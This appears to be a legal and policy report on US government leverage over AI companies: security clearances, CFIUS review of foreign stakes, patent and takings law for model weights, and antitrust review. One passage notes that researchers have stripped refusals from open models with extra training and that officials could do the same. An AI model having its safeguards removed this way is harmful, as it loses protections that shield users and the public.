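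Ali used similar reasoning in a case brought by an individual. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, he held that he could hear the case because Zaid was challenging the lack of any individual process, not a judgment about national security. Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al* reported that the government restored Zaid's clearance while it appealed, but said that intelligence agencies might revoke it again for new reasons. A company that won on the same ground could also lose its clearance again.

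On March 2, 2026, the government told the D.C. Circuit that it would drop its appeals against the firms, then changed its mind within 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal*. The court heard the firms' cases and Zaid's on May 14 and had not ruled by late summer.

At the hearing, the government's lawyer argued that courts cannot review the revocation of a clearance, even if the president acted because of the person's race or religion, or because the person refused to pay him a $1 million bribe (Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*). This follows from a strict reading of *Egan* and *Lee*. If a judge may examine the president's motive, anyone who loses a clearance can allege a bad one, and the government may have to reveal secrets to rebut the claim.

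Paul Clement, who argued for the firms, replied that the government had not defended the suspensions on their merits. According to The Texas Lawbook, he described a Perkins Coie lawyer who received a clearance in February 2025 after an exhaustive individual review and lost it weeks later along with everyone else at the firm. A judge could accept his argument without deciding whom to trust with secrets, because government investigators had already cleared the lawyer.

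The firms may still lose on the clearance suspensions. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* reported that the judges pressed both sides on the constitutional authority to withdraw clearances. The judges might strike down the rest of the orders and let the suspensions stand. A three-judge panel also cannot overrule *Lee*.

Trump's administration has kept using the power. In August 2026, it revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, President Biden's Air Force secretary, after accusing him of disclosing sensitive information about the jet Qatar had given Trump. Kendall denied disclosing classified information and hired Zaid to sue, according to the Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026). His case would be harder to win than the firms', because the government's stated reason concerns his own handling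 of secrets.

### Using the power against an AI company

The same difference would matter to an AI company. If its chief executive criticized the president and the president suspended all its employees' clearances the next day, the company could rely on the law-firm rulings to claim retaliation. If DCSA invalidated its facility clearance over an unresolved foreign investment, the company would have to ask a judge to review a prediction about security, and would probably lose. The decision is therefore more likely to last if officials use DCSA's ordinary process and keep the same kind of record that a supply-chain designation needs.

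A company's best chance in court is to challenge the government's procedure or motive for withholding a clearance. The company should ask for written reasons and immediately offer a remedy for any foreign tie, so that a refusal would look hard to explain.

A successful suspension might still achieve little. In April 2025, Trump suspended clearances at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, because it employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned within days, saying he wanted to fight the administration on his own.

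An AI company that sells mainly to businesses and consumers would have little revenue at risk if the government revoked its security clearance. If it earned $40 billion a year, $400 million of it from classified work, the revocation would put 1 percent of its revenue at risk. The military would also lose the help of the company's engineers. The threat is much more serious for a contractor like Palantir, whose business depends on classified networks, and an AI company that sells through such a contractor may feel the pressure first through that contractor.

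## Reviewing and unwinding foreign investment

When a foreign investor buys into an American AI company, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can attach conditions to the deal. The president can block the deal or, even years after it closes, order the investor to sell. The Treasury secretary chairs CFIUS, and its other voting members include the heads of the Defense, State, Justice and Commerce departments.

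### When CFIUS has jurisdiction over a stake

CFIUS gets its powers from section 721 of the Defense Production Act (govinfo, *Title 50—War and National Defense*). It can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of a US business. Control means the power, "whether exercised or not exercised", to decide important matters affecting the company. The statute sets no minimum shareholding, so a fund with 9 percent of the shares and a veto over the budget might have control, while one with 20 percent and no special rights might not.

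Congress added some minority stakes in 2018, in what the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* calls the most comprehensive revision since 2007. According to LawAI, one reason was a Pentagon report that Chinese investors were avoiding review by buying small stakes in startups, including AI startups. CFIUS can now review a minority stake in a business that deals in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data, if the investor also gets at least one of these:

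- access to technical information that is not public;
- a board seat, an observer's place on the board, or the right to nominate a director; or
- a say in important decisions about the technology, data or infrastructure, beyond voting its shares.

A stake can also come under review if the investor's rights later change. The minority-stake rules usually don't cover foreigners who invest in a fund run by Americans, provided they cannot control the fund or see the company's technical information.

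It is not entirely clear that a frontier AI company deals in critical technologies. LawAI points out that President Biden identified AI as a critical technology in an executive order, but the statute has its own list, mostly of items that other laws already control. The list includes certain export-controlled items and the "emerging and foundational technologies" controlled under section 4817, which Lutnick cited in his June letter to Anthropic. A valid letter of that kind could therefore also widen CFIUS's power over the company's investors.

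BIS no longer controls model weights as such, so government lawyers might look for another controlled item, like certain encryption software. They could also rely on personal data, because people tell chatbots about their health and finances.

### The statutory deadlines

Most filings are voluntary. The main exception is that an investor in which a foreign government has a substantial interest must file before it acquires a substantial interest in one of the three kinds of business. A voting interest below 10 percent never counts as substantial. CFIUS can also require filings for some investments in critical technologies.

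The parties can start with a declaration, a short form of about five pages. CFIUS then has 30 days to clear the deal, ask for a full notice, open its own review, or tell the parties that it cannot decide from the declaration alone. The parties can instead start with a full notice. If they concede that CFIUS has jurisdiction, it must comment on the notice within 10 business days. The main review period starts when CFIUS accepts the notice.

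| Stage | Maximum length | Latest day it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 45 days | Day 45 |
| Investigation, if the review leaves a concern | 45 days | Day 90 |
| Extension in extraordinary circumstances | 15 days | Day 105 |
| President's decision | 15 days | Day 120 |

The director of national intelligence must assess the threat by day 30. If a foreign government would gain control, CFIUS normally has to open an investigation. While it works, CFIUS can suspend a deal that has not closed. Parties that run out of time often get CFIUS's permission to withdraw their notice and file again, which restarts the clock. The clock also stops during a government shutdown, so if Congress missed its December 11 funding deadline, every pending deal would have to wait.

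CFIUS can also review a deal that nobody filed. The statute sets no time limit, and Congress requires CFIUS to look for such deals. In 2023, Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration had made a fund backed by Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, sell its shares in Rain AI, a chip startup. CFIUS can reopen a deal it has cleared only if a party gave false or incomplete information, or seriously broke the conditions CFIUS set and no other remedy would work. An AI company with an important foreign investor therefore has a reason to file even when the law does not require it.

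### Mitigation agreements

CFIUS usually prefers conditions to a ban. It can negotiate them with any party to the deal, including the American company, or impose them. An agreement with an AI company might bar the investor from accessing model weights, require a government-approved security director, and require the parties to pay for an outside auditor. If a party breaks the terms, CFIUS can fine it, seek an injunction, and require that party to file any new deals with CFIUS for the next five years.

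These conditions can give the government a say in the company long after the investment. The statute requires officials to review old agreements periodically and end those no longer needed, but it sets no expiry date. In February 2025, President Trump published an investment policy that called for replacing open-ended agreements with specific steps that companies could finish by a set date. But four months later, his administration obtained a permanent veto over decisions at U.S. Steel.

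### The golden share in U.S. Steel

In December 2023, Japan's Nippon Steel offered to buy U.S. Steel for about 40 percent above the market price. The steelworkers' union objected, as did Biden and Trump, who were both running for president. CFIUS found a threat to national security but could not agree on a remedy, so it sent the decision to Biden. He blocked the deal on January 3, 2025, in an order that allowed later presidents to reconsider. The companies sued, and in April Trump ordered a new review.

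The *Harvard Law Review* comment *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* describes the terms on which Trump approved the purchase that June. Nippon promised to invest $11 billion. The government also received a "golden share", which carries no economic interest, unlike the ordinary stock the government has acquired in companies such as Intel. The share lets the government appoint one independent director and veto:

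- cuts to the promised investment;
- a change of U.S. Steel's name or headquarters, according to PublicSource, a Pittsburgh news site;
- the transfer of production or jobs abroad;
- the closing or idling of existing plants; and
- the purchase of competing businesses.

Trump, or someone he chooses, holds these powers while he is president. They then pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments, according to securities filings described in the Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025).

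The government used the share within three months. In September 2025, U.S. Steel told the 800 workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that operations would stop in November, though the company planned to keep paying them, Fortune (2025) reported. The White House said Lutnick had told the company Trump would use his veto, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant*. U.S. Steel kept the plant running.

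The *Harvard Law Review* comment considers the share legally secure. CFIUS may impose "any agreement or condition" that resolves the security concern, and the executive branch largely defines that concern for itself. The comment also argues that a veto is more flexible than a fixed rule, because the company can try to persuade officials not to use it.

The conditions are legally weakest in their link to the foreign buyer. The statute requires an agreement to address a risk that arises from the deal. A foreign owner might well move steel production abroad, but it is harder to see why Japanese ownership would make a change of name dangerous. The company's consent is also weak evidence that the terms were lawful, since refusing them would have meant losing the deal. But Nippon and U.S. Steel both wanted the purchase, so neither had much reason to sue over the conditions.

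A golden share in an AI company could plausibly let the government veto the transfer of weights or data centers abroad. Officials would find it harder to justify a veto over the company's limits on military use, because American founders can write such limits without foreign influence. A company that badly needed the investment might accept that veto anyway.

### Foreign stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic

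SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, has the largest foreign stake listed here. 每日经济新闻's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026) reports that SoftBank completed the last $10 billion installment of its latest investment in OpenAI on October 1. That brought its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13 percent, the percentage SoftBank had projected in February in *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026).

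Anthropic has taken money from foreign governments. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a $30 billion funding round in February with the American firm Coatue (GIC, 2026), and was one of six investors that led the next round. Biddle (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* that Abu Dhabi also owns part of the company.

| Investor | Company | Known size | Basis for CFIUS review |
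|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank (Japan) | OpenAI | About 13 percent | Special rights, access to technical information, or control |
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | Part of a $30 billion round, and of others | The same |
| Abu Dhabi | Anthropic | Biddle gives no figure | The same |
| Amazon (US) | Anthropic | 14.7 percent, projected | None |
| Google (US) | Anthropic | 13.7 percent, projected | None |

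A 13 percent stake does not by itself give SoftBank control of OpenAI. CFIUS would examine whether SoftBank can nominate a director, block major decisions or see technical information, and would look closely at any such rights in the two companies' joint data center projects. The exception for investors in American-run funds would not apply, because SoftBank invested through a fund it runs itself.

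GIC's February investment in Anthropic was probably too small to trigger the filing requirement for government-owned investors. Investors in the whole round bought about 8 percent of the company at a $380 billion valuation, and GIC supplied only part of the money. CFIUS could still review the stake if it came with one of the listed rights.

The founders' voting power also makes foreign control of Anthropic unlikely. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that a company the founders own would hold 50.1 percent of the votes after the public offering, while Amazon's and Google's shares would generally carry none. If a foreign fund buys ordinary shares on the stock market, with no special rights, CFIUS has almost nothing to review.

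### Why timing matters

The power is most useful to officials just before a company closes a funding round, when they can extract a concession without blocking the deal. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a month more than it earns and is waiting for $5 billion from a foreign fund. If CFIUS takes the full 120 days to review the deal, the company must find about $4 billion elsewhere, perhaps on worse terms. Other investors may also hesitate until they know the outcome.

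The company can protect itself by offering foreign investors passive shares from the start, or by closing with its American investors first and taking the foreign money later. Both options are easier for a company that many people want to fund.

After the money arrives, the government has less leverage over the company. An order to sell the shares would hurt the investor most, because the company keeps the cash and someone else buys the shares. Anthropic is especially hard to pressure this way. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its November share sale and a private sale alongside it. Google and the chipmaker Broadcom together bought $11 billion of the shares, and CFIUS cannot review either purchase because both buyers are American.

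To use this power, the president must find credible evidence that a foreign person acquiring an interest in a company might threaten national security, so a company with only domestic owners is almost immune to it.

Investors from allied countries have less protection than they once seemed to. In a 2024 survey, LawAI counted six deals that presidents had blocked since 2012, all involving Chinese buyers. President Biden later blocked Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, from buying U.S. Steel.

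### Ralls v. CFIUS and later challenges

Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon in 2012 without first notifying CFIUS. The sites were near airspace that the Navy used for training. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them within 90 days, and the company sued.

The statute bars judges from reviewing the president's actions and findings under section 721. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls could still claim it had been denied due process. Ralls had acquired property under state law, and the government had taken it away without showing the company any of the evidence behind the decision. The court therefore ruled that the government owed Ralls the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond. The judges did not question Obama's view of the threat, and Ralls and the government settled in 2015.

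A foreign investor can force the government to explain its decision but will rarely get it overturned. Courts have not settled whether they can hear other constitutional claims, such as a claim that the president blocked a deal to punish a company for its speech. The bar on judicial review covers the president's decisions but not those of CFIUS, so a company has more room to challenge a mitigation condition. It must bring that challenge directly in the D.C. Circuit, where the government can show judges classified evidence that the company never sees.

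Later suits have settled little. TikTok argued in 2020 that CFIUS had exceeded its powers and taken its property without compensation, but the courts never finally decided those claims, and Congress later passed a law ordering its sale. U.S. Steel and Nippon claimed that Biden had decided against them for political reasons before CFIUS finished its work. Trump then approved their deal, which ended the dispute before a court ruled.

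### Screening in Britain and the European Union

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 covers domestic as well as foreign buyers, so domestic ownership offers much less protection from review than it does under CFIUS. A British investor that raises its stake in an AI business above 25 percent may have to notify the government. Ministers can also review purchases and licenses of assets such as software, algorithms and trade secrets. In 2022, they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a Beijing company. An American developer with British operations could face both CFIUS and British reviews of the same investment.

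British courts can review these orders but give ministers wide latitude. In 2024 the High Court upheld an order that made LetterOne, an investment firm with sanctioned Russian shareholders, sell a regional broadband provider.

The European Union's 2019 regulation lets the European Commission and member states comment on a foreign investment, but only the country where it takes place can block it. Negotiators agreed on a revised regulation in December 2025. It requires every member state to screen investments in certain sensitive fields, including AI, and also covers investments by EU companies under non-EU control. National governments still make the final decision. They have 18 months to adapt after the regulation takes effect, so the 2019 rules still applied in late 2026.

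| | United States | Britain | EU, revised rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Foreign control, or a minority stake with special rights in a sensitive business | Crossing 25, 50 or 75 percent of an AI business; ministers can also review smaller stakes that give material influence | Foreign investment in listed fields, including some AI |
| Deadline | 120 days at most after CFIUS accepts a notice | 30 working days to screen, then 30 more, which ministers can extend by 45 | 45 days for the first national stage |
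| Deals nobody reported | No statutory time limit | Usually five years, and within six months of ministers learning of the deal | At least 15 months after completion, in the Commission's 2024 draft |
| Remedies | Conditions, a ban or a forced sale | The same; a deal that skips a required notification is void | National governments impose conditions or a ban |

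## Taking patents, trade secrets and model weights

Foreign-investment review can change who owns an AI company, but it does not give the government the company's technology. How easily officials can get the technology depends on whether it is patented. Any federal agency can use a patented invention without the owner's permission and pay later. No comparable statute lets officials take training methods, source code or model weights. If they take them under some other authority, the Constitution requires them to pay.

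| Asset | What protects it | What officials need in order to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | A right to exclude others, usually for 20 years from filing, in exchange for publishing the invention | Nothing from the company |
| Trade secrets, such as training methods and code | State and federal trade-secret law, for as long as the company keeps them secret; copyright in code that people wrote | The information, and people who can apply it |
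| Model weights | Trade-secret law, contracts and computer security; copyright is uncertain | A copy of the files, chips and software to run them, and legal authority to take them |

The main federal law on stolen trade secrets, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, exempts lawful government activity. Copyright also offers little protection, because a company can claim only money if the government copies its code. The best protection for trade secrets and model weights is therefore that officials do not have them.

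### Using a patent without permission

The government's power over patents comes from section 1498 of Title 28, the U.S. Code's *Patent and copyright cases*. It works in four steps:

1. An agency uses a patented invention, or authorizes a contractor to use it for government work. It does not have to negotiate with the owner first or declare an emergency.
2. If the owner sues the contractor, the contractor can answer that it was working for the government with permission. The owner must then sue the United States instead.
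3. The owner brings its claim in the Court of Federal Claims and has to prove that the patent covers what the government used. Government lawyers can argue that the patent is invalid.
4. If the owner wins, the court awards "reasonable and entire compensation", usually a royalty. It cannot order the government to stop.

Small companies and independent inventors can also recover their legal costs, but a developer with more than 500 employees generally cannot.

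The Congressional Research Service (1989) described the government's use of a patent without the owner's permission as eminent domain, the power a government uses to take land for a road, except that the agency takes a license. Congress passed the first version of the law in 1910. In 1918 it made the government liable in most cases for its contractors' use too, according to Knowledge Ecology International's *History of 28 USC 1498, as reported in Zoltek Corp v US*. An owner may wait decades for a case to end. Zoltek, a carbon fiber maker, sued in 1996 over materials in military aircraft, and in 2016 an appeals court was still ruling on whether its patent was valid.

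A government can lower a drug's price just by threatening to override its patent. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US health secretary suggested he might buy generic copies of Cipro, Bayer's patented antibiotic. Bayer agreed to charge 95 cents a pill instead of $1.77. The Engelberg Center at New York University has argued that the government could have used section 1498 to relieve the 2020 shortage of remdesivir, a COVID-19 drug.

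A drug patent is valuable to the government because a chemist who reads it can often make the drug. An AI patent reveals much less of what makes a model good. Google holds a patent on the transformer, the design behind most large language models, but its researchers published that design in 2017. Under section 1498, the Pentagon could authorize a contractor to use a patented training technique, but it could not make the patent's owner hand over its training data, its code or the results of failed experiments. If a company never applies for a patent, officials have nothing to use under this law.

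Agencies have a second power over inventions that the government helped pay for. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, the government gets a free license to use such an invention for its own purposes. It can also "march in" and make the owner license the invention to other companies if the owner has not put it to practical use or if public health or safety requires it. No agency had ever completed a march-in when Lutnick began the process against Harvard's patents in August 2025. March-in rights give the government very little leverage over frontier AI companies, because these companies pay for most of their research themselves and the act does not automatically cover prototype agreements like Anthropic's with the Pentagon.

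### Secrecy orders and nuclear information

The government can also stop an inventor from publishing. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office must issue a secrecy order if the head of an interested agency concludes that disclosing an invention would harm national security. An order lasts a year, and agencies can renew it repeatedly (USPTO, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, 2025). While it is in force, the office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent. The applicant can petition to have the order lifted, but the office forwards the petition to a defense agency, which decides.

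The latest official table in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024. The patent office issued 356 new orders that year, up from 45 in 2020. None of them was a "John Doe" order, the kind that binds a private inventor. *Your patent sucks*, by the patent attorney Hansen (2026), gives a more recent total of 6,543 and counts 18 John Doe orders in fiscal 2025. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) calls John Doe orders constitutionally suspect because they restrain a private person's speech in advance.

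An inventor who discloses an invention despite a secrecy order faces a fine of up to $10,000 and two years in prison. The inventor can claim compensation, but Hansen points out that it is hard to prove what an invention would have earned if it never reached the market. An AI developer can most easily avoid a secrecy order by not filing for a patent, since the orders apply only to inventions in patent applications. An order also does not require the developer to hand over anything beyond what is in the application.

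The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 goes further because it applies even if no one files an application. It makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone works it out, even a private person using public sources. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material.

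If a model could produce a workable bomb design, officials might argue that its weights contain this kind of secret and try to restrict access to them. That argument is untested, and it would not entitle officials to a copy of the weights. LawAI ranked the act among the less promising powers over AI. Mark and Scher treat it as a model for a new law that would classify dangerous AI research. They warn that such a law would have to pass the First Amendment's strictest test for advance censorship, which requires the government to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights.

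The act also has a section that let officials license important atomic patents to other companies in return for a royalty to the owner. It covers only patents applied for before September 1979, so it is now useful mainly as a template for Congress.

### What counts as a taking

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". The clause sets a condition on the power to take property but does not grant that power. Officials who want model weights still need a statute that authorizes the taking, even if they offer to pay.

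Trade secrets count as property for this purpose. The Supreme Court decided this in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a case about test data that cost a pesticide maker more than $23.6 million to produce. Monsanto had to give the data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell its products. Congress then let the agency use the data to assess competitors' products and publish some of it. The Court's answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto handed the data over:

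- **Before October 1972**, the law made no promise of confidentiality, so using or publishing the data was not a taking.
- **From October 1972 to September 1978**, the law promised to protect trade secrets, so breaking the promise could be a taking.
- **After September 1978**, the law warned companies how the agency would use their data, so a company that submitted data had accepted those terms.

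The Court held that the criminal law against leaks by federal employees did not amount to a promise of confidentiality. An AI company should therefore get an express promise before it gives officials access to a model for testing, and it should label its trade secrets.

In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government must always pay when it takes movable goods such as a car, just as when it takes a house. A Depression-era program required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 percent in one year. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them about $680,000. The Court also quoted an old ruling that the government cannot use a patent without compensation.

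*Horne* also limits what Congress can demand from a company in return for permission to sell. Government lawyers argued that the growers had accepted the program by choosing to sell raisins, as Monsanto had accepted the EPA's terms. The Court replied that selling raisins is an ordinary use of property, not a special benefit like a permit to sell hazardous chemicals. If Congress required developers to deposit their weights with the government before releasing a model, the case could depend on whether a judge saw releasing the model as an ordinary use of property or a special benefit. The government's argument would be stronger for a model that can break into computer networks than for one that drafts emails.

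The third case, the Supreme Court's *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), concerned a California rule that let union organizers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court found a taking even though the growers kept their land and could work it as before, because the state had given other people a right to enter. A temporary appropriation is also a taking, and its length affects only the amount of compensation owed.

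*Cedar Point* also distinguishes physical takings from regulatory ones. If the government takes property for itself or someone else, it must pay. If it only restricts how owners use their property, judges weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, and owners often lose. The export-control order of June 2026 restricted how Anthropic could use its own models, so judges would have applied this balancing test to a takings claim. An order to deliver the weights would look much more like a physical taking, as in the raisin program.

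### Why a claim for money rarely stops a taking

Companies seldom succeed in blocking a transfer by arguing that it serves no public use. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed a city to take people's homes as part of an economic development plan. The *Monsanto* ruling is closer to AI because the direct beneficiaries were Monsanto's competitors. The Court accepted this because Congress wanted to avoid duplicate research and increase competition. Congress could give the same reasons for sharing one developer's weights with another.

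Judges will not normally stop a taking if a law authorizes it and the owner can sue for payment afterward, because the Constitution does not require the government to pay first. The company must hand over the property and then sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which may take years.

A company that wants an injunction should therefore argue that the government had no authority to issue the order. The steel companies won in 1952 because Truman had no power to seize their mills, whether or not he paid. A retaliation claim could also support an injunction. These arguments are in some tension with a claim for compensation, because the Court of Federal Claims awards compensation only for takings that officials had authority to carry out. The company may have to argue in one court that the order was unauthorized and in another that, if it was authorized, the government owes money.

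*Horne* allowed the family to argue, as a defense against the fine, that the demand was unconstitutional, without first paying the fine and suing to get it back. A developer fined for withholding its weights would try the same defense, though the ruling rested partly on the particular farm law involved.

### Whether a copy is a taking

If officials copied a developer's weights and left the originals in place, government lawyers would say they had taken nothing, because the company would still have its customers, its income and its right to stop everyone else from using the weights. The harm in *Monsanto* came from disclosure and from competitors' benefiting from the data, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote separately that an agency's internal use of a secret is different from publishing it. *Cedar Point* was about people walking onto land, and the Justice Department's *Reply Brief for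 the Appellant* in *Monsanto* called comparisons between using data and physically invading property overdrawn.

The government could also cite a 2021 Texas Supreme Court ruling that a public university had not automatically taken a photographer's property by posting his copyrighted picture without permission, because he could still use and license it. The US Supreme Court told the Texas court to reconsider in light of *Cedar Point*, and in 2022 the Texas court reached the same result.

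The company would answer that the photograph was already public, whereas a trade secret is worth money because other people do not have it. The Supreme Court wrote in *Monsanto* that the owner loses the property once others may use the data, and it called the data's remaining usefulness to Monsanto "irrelevant". The farmers in *Cedar Point* also lost only the right to keep people out. And a government that runs its own copy has taken a service it would otherwise have bought.

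The company has the better argument, especially if officials use legal force to get into a system it keeps closed. If the company voluntarily gave officials the weights for testing and they used the weights for something else, the result would depend on the agreement's terms. But even if the company wins on this point, it may receive little money if the government keeps the copy to itself.

### A hypothetical valuation

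Courts normally award the property's market value at the time of the taking. Developers rarely sell the weights of their best models, so a judge would have few past sale prices to compare and would have to rely on experts' estimates.

Suppose a model earns its developer $6 billion a year after the cost of serving it and will stay competitive for another 18 months. Its remaining value is $9 billion, ignoring interest. The government's purchases account for $150 million of the yearly profit. These figures are invented.

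| Government action | Company's claim | Government's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs its own copy for one year | $240 million | $150 million |
| Gives a copy to a competitor | $4.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Takes the weights and makes the company stop using them | $9 billion | $6 billion |

Under the one-year license, the company loses the government's business, worth $150 million. It also claims that a second copy adds a 2 percent risk of theft. If a theft would do as much damage as giving the model to a competitor, that risk adds $90 million to the company's expected loss. The government would refuse to pay for a theft that has not happened.

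In the second case, the competitor wins a quarter of the developer's business, worth $2.25 billion over 18 months. Price competition then cuts the profit on the rest by a third, which costs the developer another $2.25 billion. The government might reply that the competitor would have caught up within six months anyway, so the government caused only a third of the loss.

If the government acquired a model outright, it would ask what a sensible buyer would pay. If a buyer could train an equivalent model in six months for $3 billion, purchasing this one would save it that $3 billion and let it earn six months of additional profit. If that profit were also $3 billion, the buyer would pay at most $6 billion. It would pay less if anyone could download a comparable model.

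The market-value rule usually excludes an owner's wider business losses. A developer that had to withdraw its best model might lose customers who would also have bought the next one, and might get no compensation for that loss.

### What a copy lacks

A government that takes a model's weights also needs suitable chips and software to run them. A frontier model needs many chips working together, and an agency that wants to serve thousands of analysts needs many such groups of chips. The software divides the model among the chips and handles requests. If the developer wrote it for Google's chips, government engineers would have to adapt it before they could run the model on Nvidia's.

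Much of a commercial product is also outside the weights, including the tools that let a model search files or run programs and the filters that catch dangerous requests. Officials could demand these too, but they would still need help from the developer's engineers, who are free to resign.

If officials have the weights, they can train the model further themselves, which a contract may not allow. Researchers have removed most refusals from openly available models with modest amounts of extra training, so the Pentagon could probably do the same without forcing the developer to help. That would avoid much of the dispute over compelled speech that ordering the developer to retrain the model would cause. The retrained model would need new tests, because the extra training might damage its other abilities.

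The copy would also soon be out of date, and the agency could not train a successor without the training data, the code and far more computing power than it takes to run the old model. A copy would therefore be most useful for a fixed task, such as sorting a backlog of intercepted messages, and much less useful for defending networks against attackers whose own models keep improving.

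## Bringing antitrust cases and reviewing mergers

Antitrust law lets the government challenge a company's agreements with its rivals, its methods of keeping a dominant position, and its mergers. A monopoly case can last more than six years, but a company waiting for merger approval may come under pressure within a month.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both bring antitrust cases and review mergers. The FTC also enforces consumer protection law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bars agreements that unreasonably restrain trade and forbids companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly by means other than competing on the merits. The Clayton Act of 1914 bars mergers and share purchases that may substantially lessen competition.

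Congress designed the FTC to be independent of the president, but a Supreme Court decision has since left it as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. State attorneys general can also sue, even if a company has satisfied federal regulators. States that sued to block Paramount Skydance's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery settled for concessions (Law360's *States Settle Challenge Of Paramount's Warner Bros. Deal*).

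### How merger review creates leverage

Companies must report most deals worth more than about $134 million before closing them. The review then goes through these steps:

1. The companies notify both agencies and wait 30 days.
2. If officials still have concerns, they issue a "second request" for documents and data, which often takes months to answer.
3. Once both companies have substantially complied, they must wait another 30 days. They often promise to wait longer so that officials have time to decide.
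4. Officials drop the matter, negotiate a settlement, or ask a judge to block the deal. They cannot block it themselves.

Delay can defeat a merger that a court would have allowed. Suppose an AI developer agrees to buy a chip startup, and either side may walk away after 12 months. The companies must wait 30 days after notifying the government, spend 120 days answering its demand for more information (the "second request"), and then wait another 30. They promise not to close the deal for 60 days after that, and a judge needs 150 more to rule. The total is 390 days, so either company could abandon the deal before the ruling. Officials can therefore win concessions as early as day 30, when they decide whether to issue the second request.

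Google announced its $32 billion purchase of Wiz, a cybersecurity company, in March 2025 and had the Justice Department's clearance by early November.

AI companies can often avoid this process. The notification rules cover purchases of voting shares and assets, but Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic generally carry no votes. In 2024, Microsoft paid the AI startup Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models, and hired most of its staff without buying the company. The FTC reportedly opened an inquiry into whether Microsoft had structured the deal to escape review. Officials can still sue over an unreported deal, but the companies can complete it without waiting for review.

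### Demands for information

Both agencies can send a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena and can require documents, written answers or testimony. A company normally has at most 20 days to ask the FTC to cancel or narrow a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the agency must ask a judge to enforce the demand, and the judge applies the same lenient test as for a section 705 subpoena.

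Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act also lets the FTC order companies to supply information for a study, even if it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. In January 2024, the FTC voted 3–0 to send such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and gave them 45 days to respond. Fortune (2024) noted that these studies can take years and that the agency may use what it learns to open an investigation.

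FTC staff published a report on January 17, 2025, about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies got rights to revenue, consultation and some control or exclusivity, and the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and for rivals to get computing power. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chairman three days later, dissented from part of the report.

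### Why monopoly cases take years

To win a monopoly case, the government has to define a market, prove that the company dominates it, and show that the company used unlawful means. Both sides spend years collecting documents and hiring economists.

| Stage | Google search | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Government sues | October 20, 2020 | December 9, 2020 |
| Trial begins | September 2023 | April 2025 |
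| Ruling | August 5, 2024: Google unlawfully kept its monopoly | November 18, 2025: Meta wins |
| Remedy | September 2, 2025: judge refuses to make Google sell its Chrome browser | None |
| On appeal in late 2026 | Both sides want changes | FTC wants the case reinstated |

The judge in the Google search case barred the company from making exclusive distribution contracts, including those for its Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. But he let Google keep paying companies such as Apple to feature its search engine. On appeal, enforcers want the court to reverse his decision on those payments (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)), while Google argues that it won customers by competing on the merits. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the two sides jointly asked the D.C.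 Circuit to hear arguments as soon as December 9, 2026, more than six years after the complaint.

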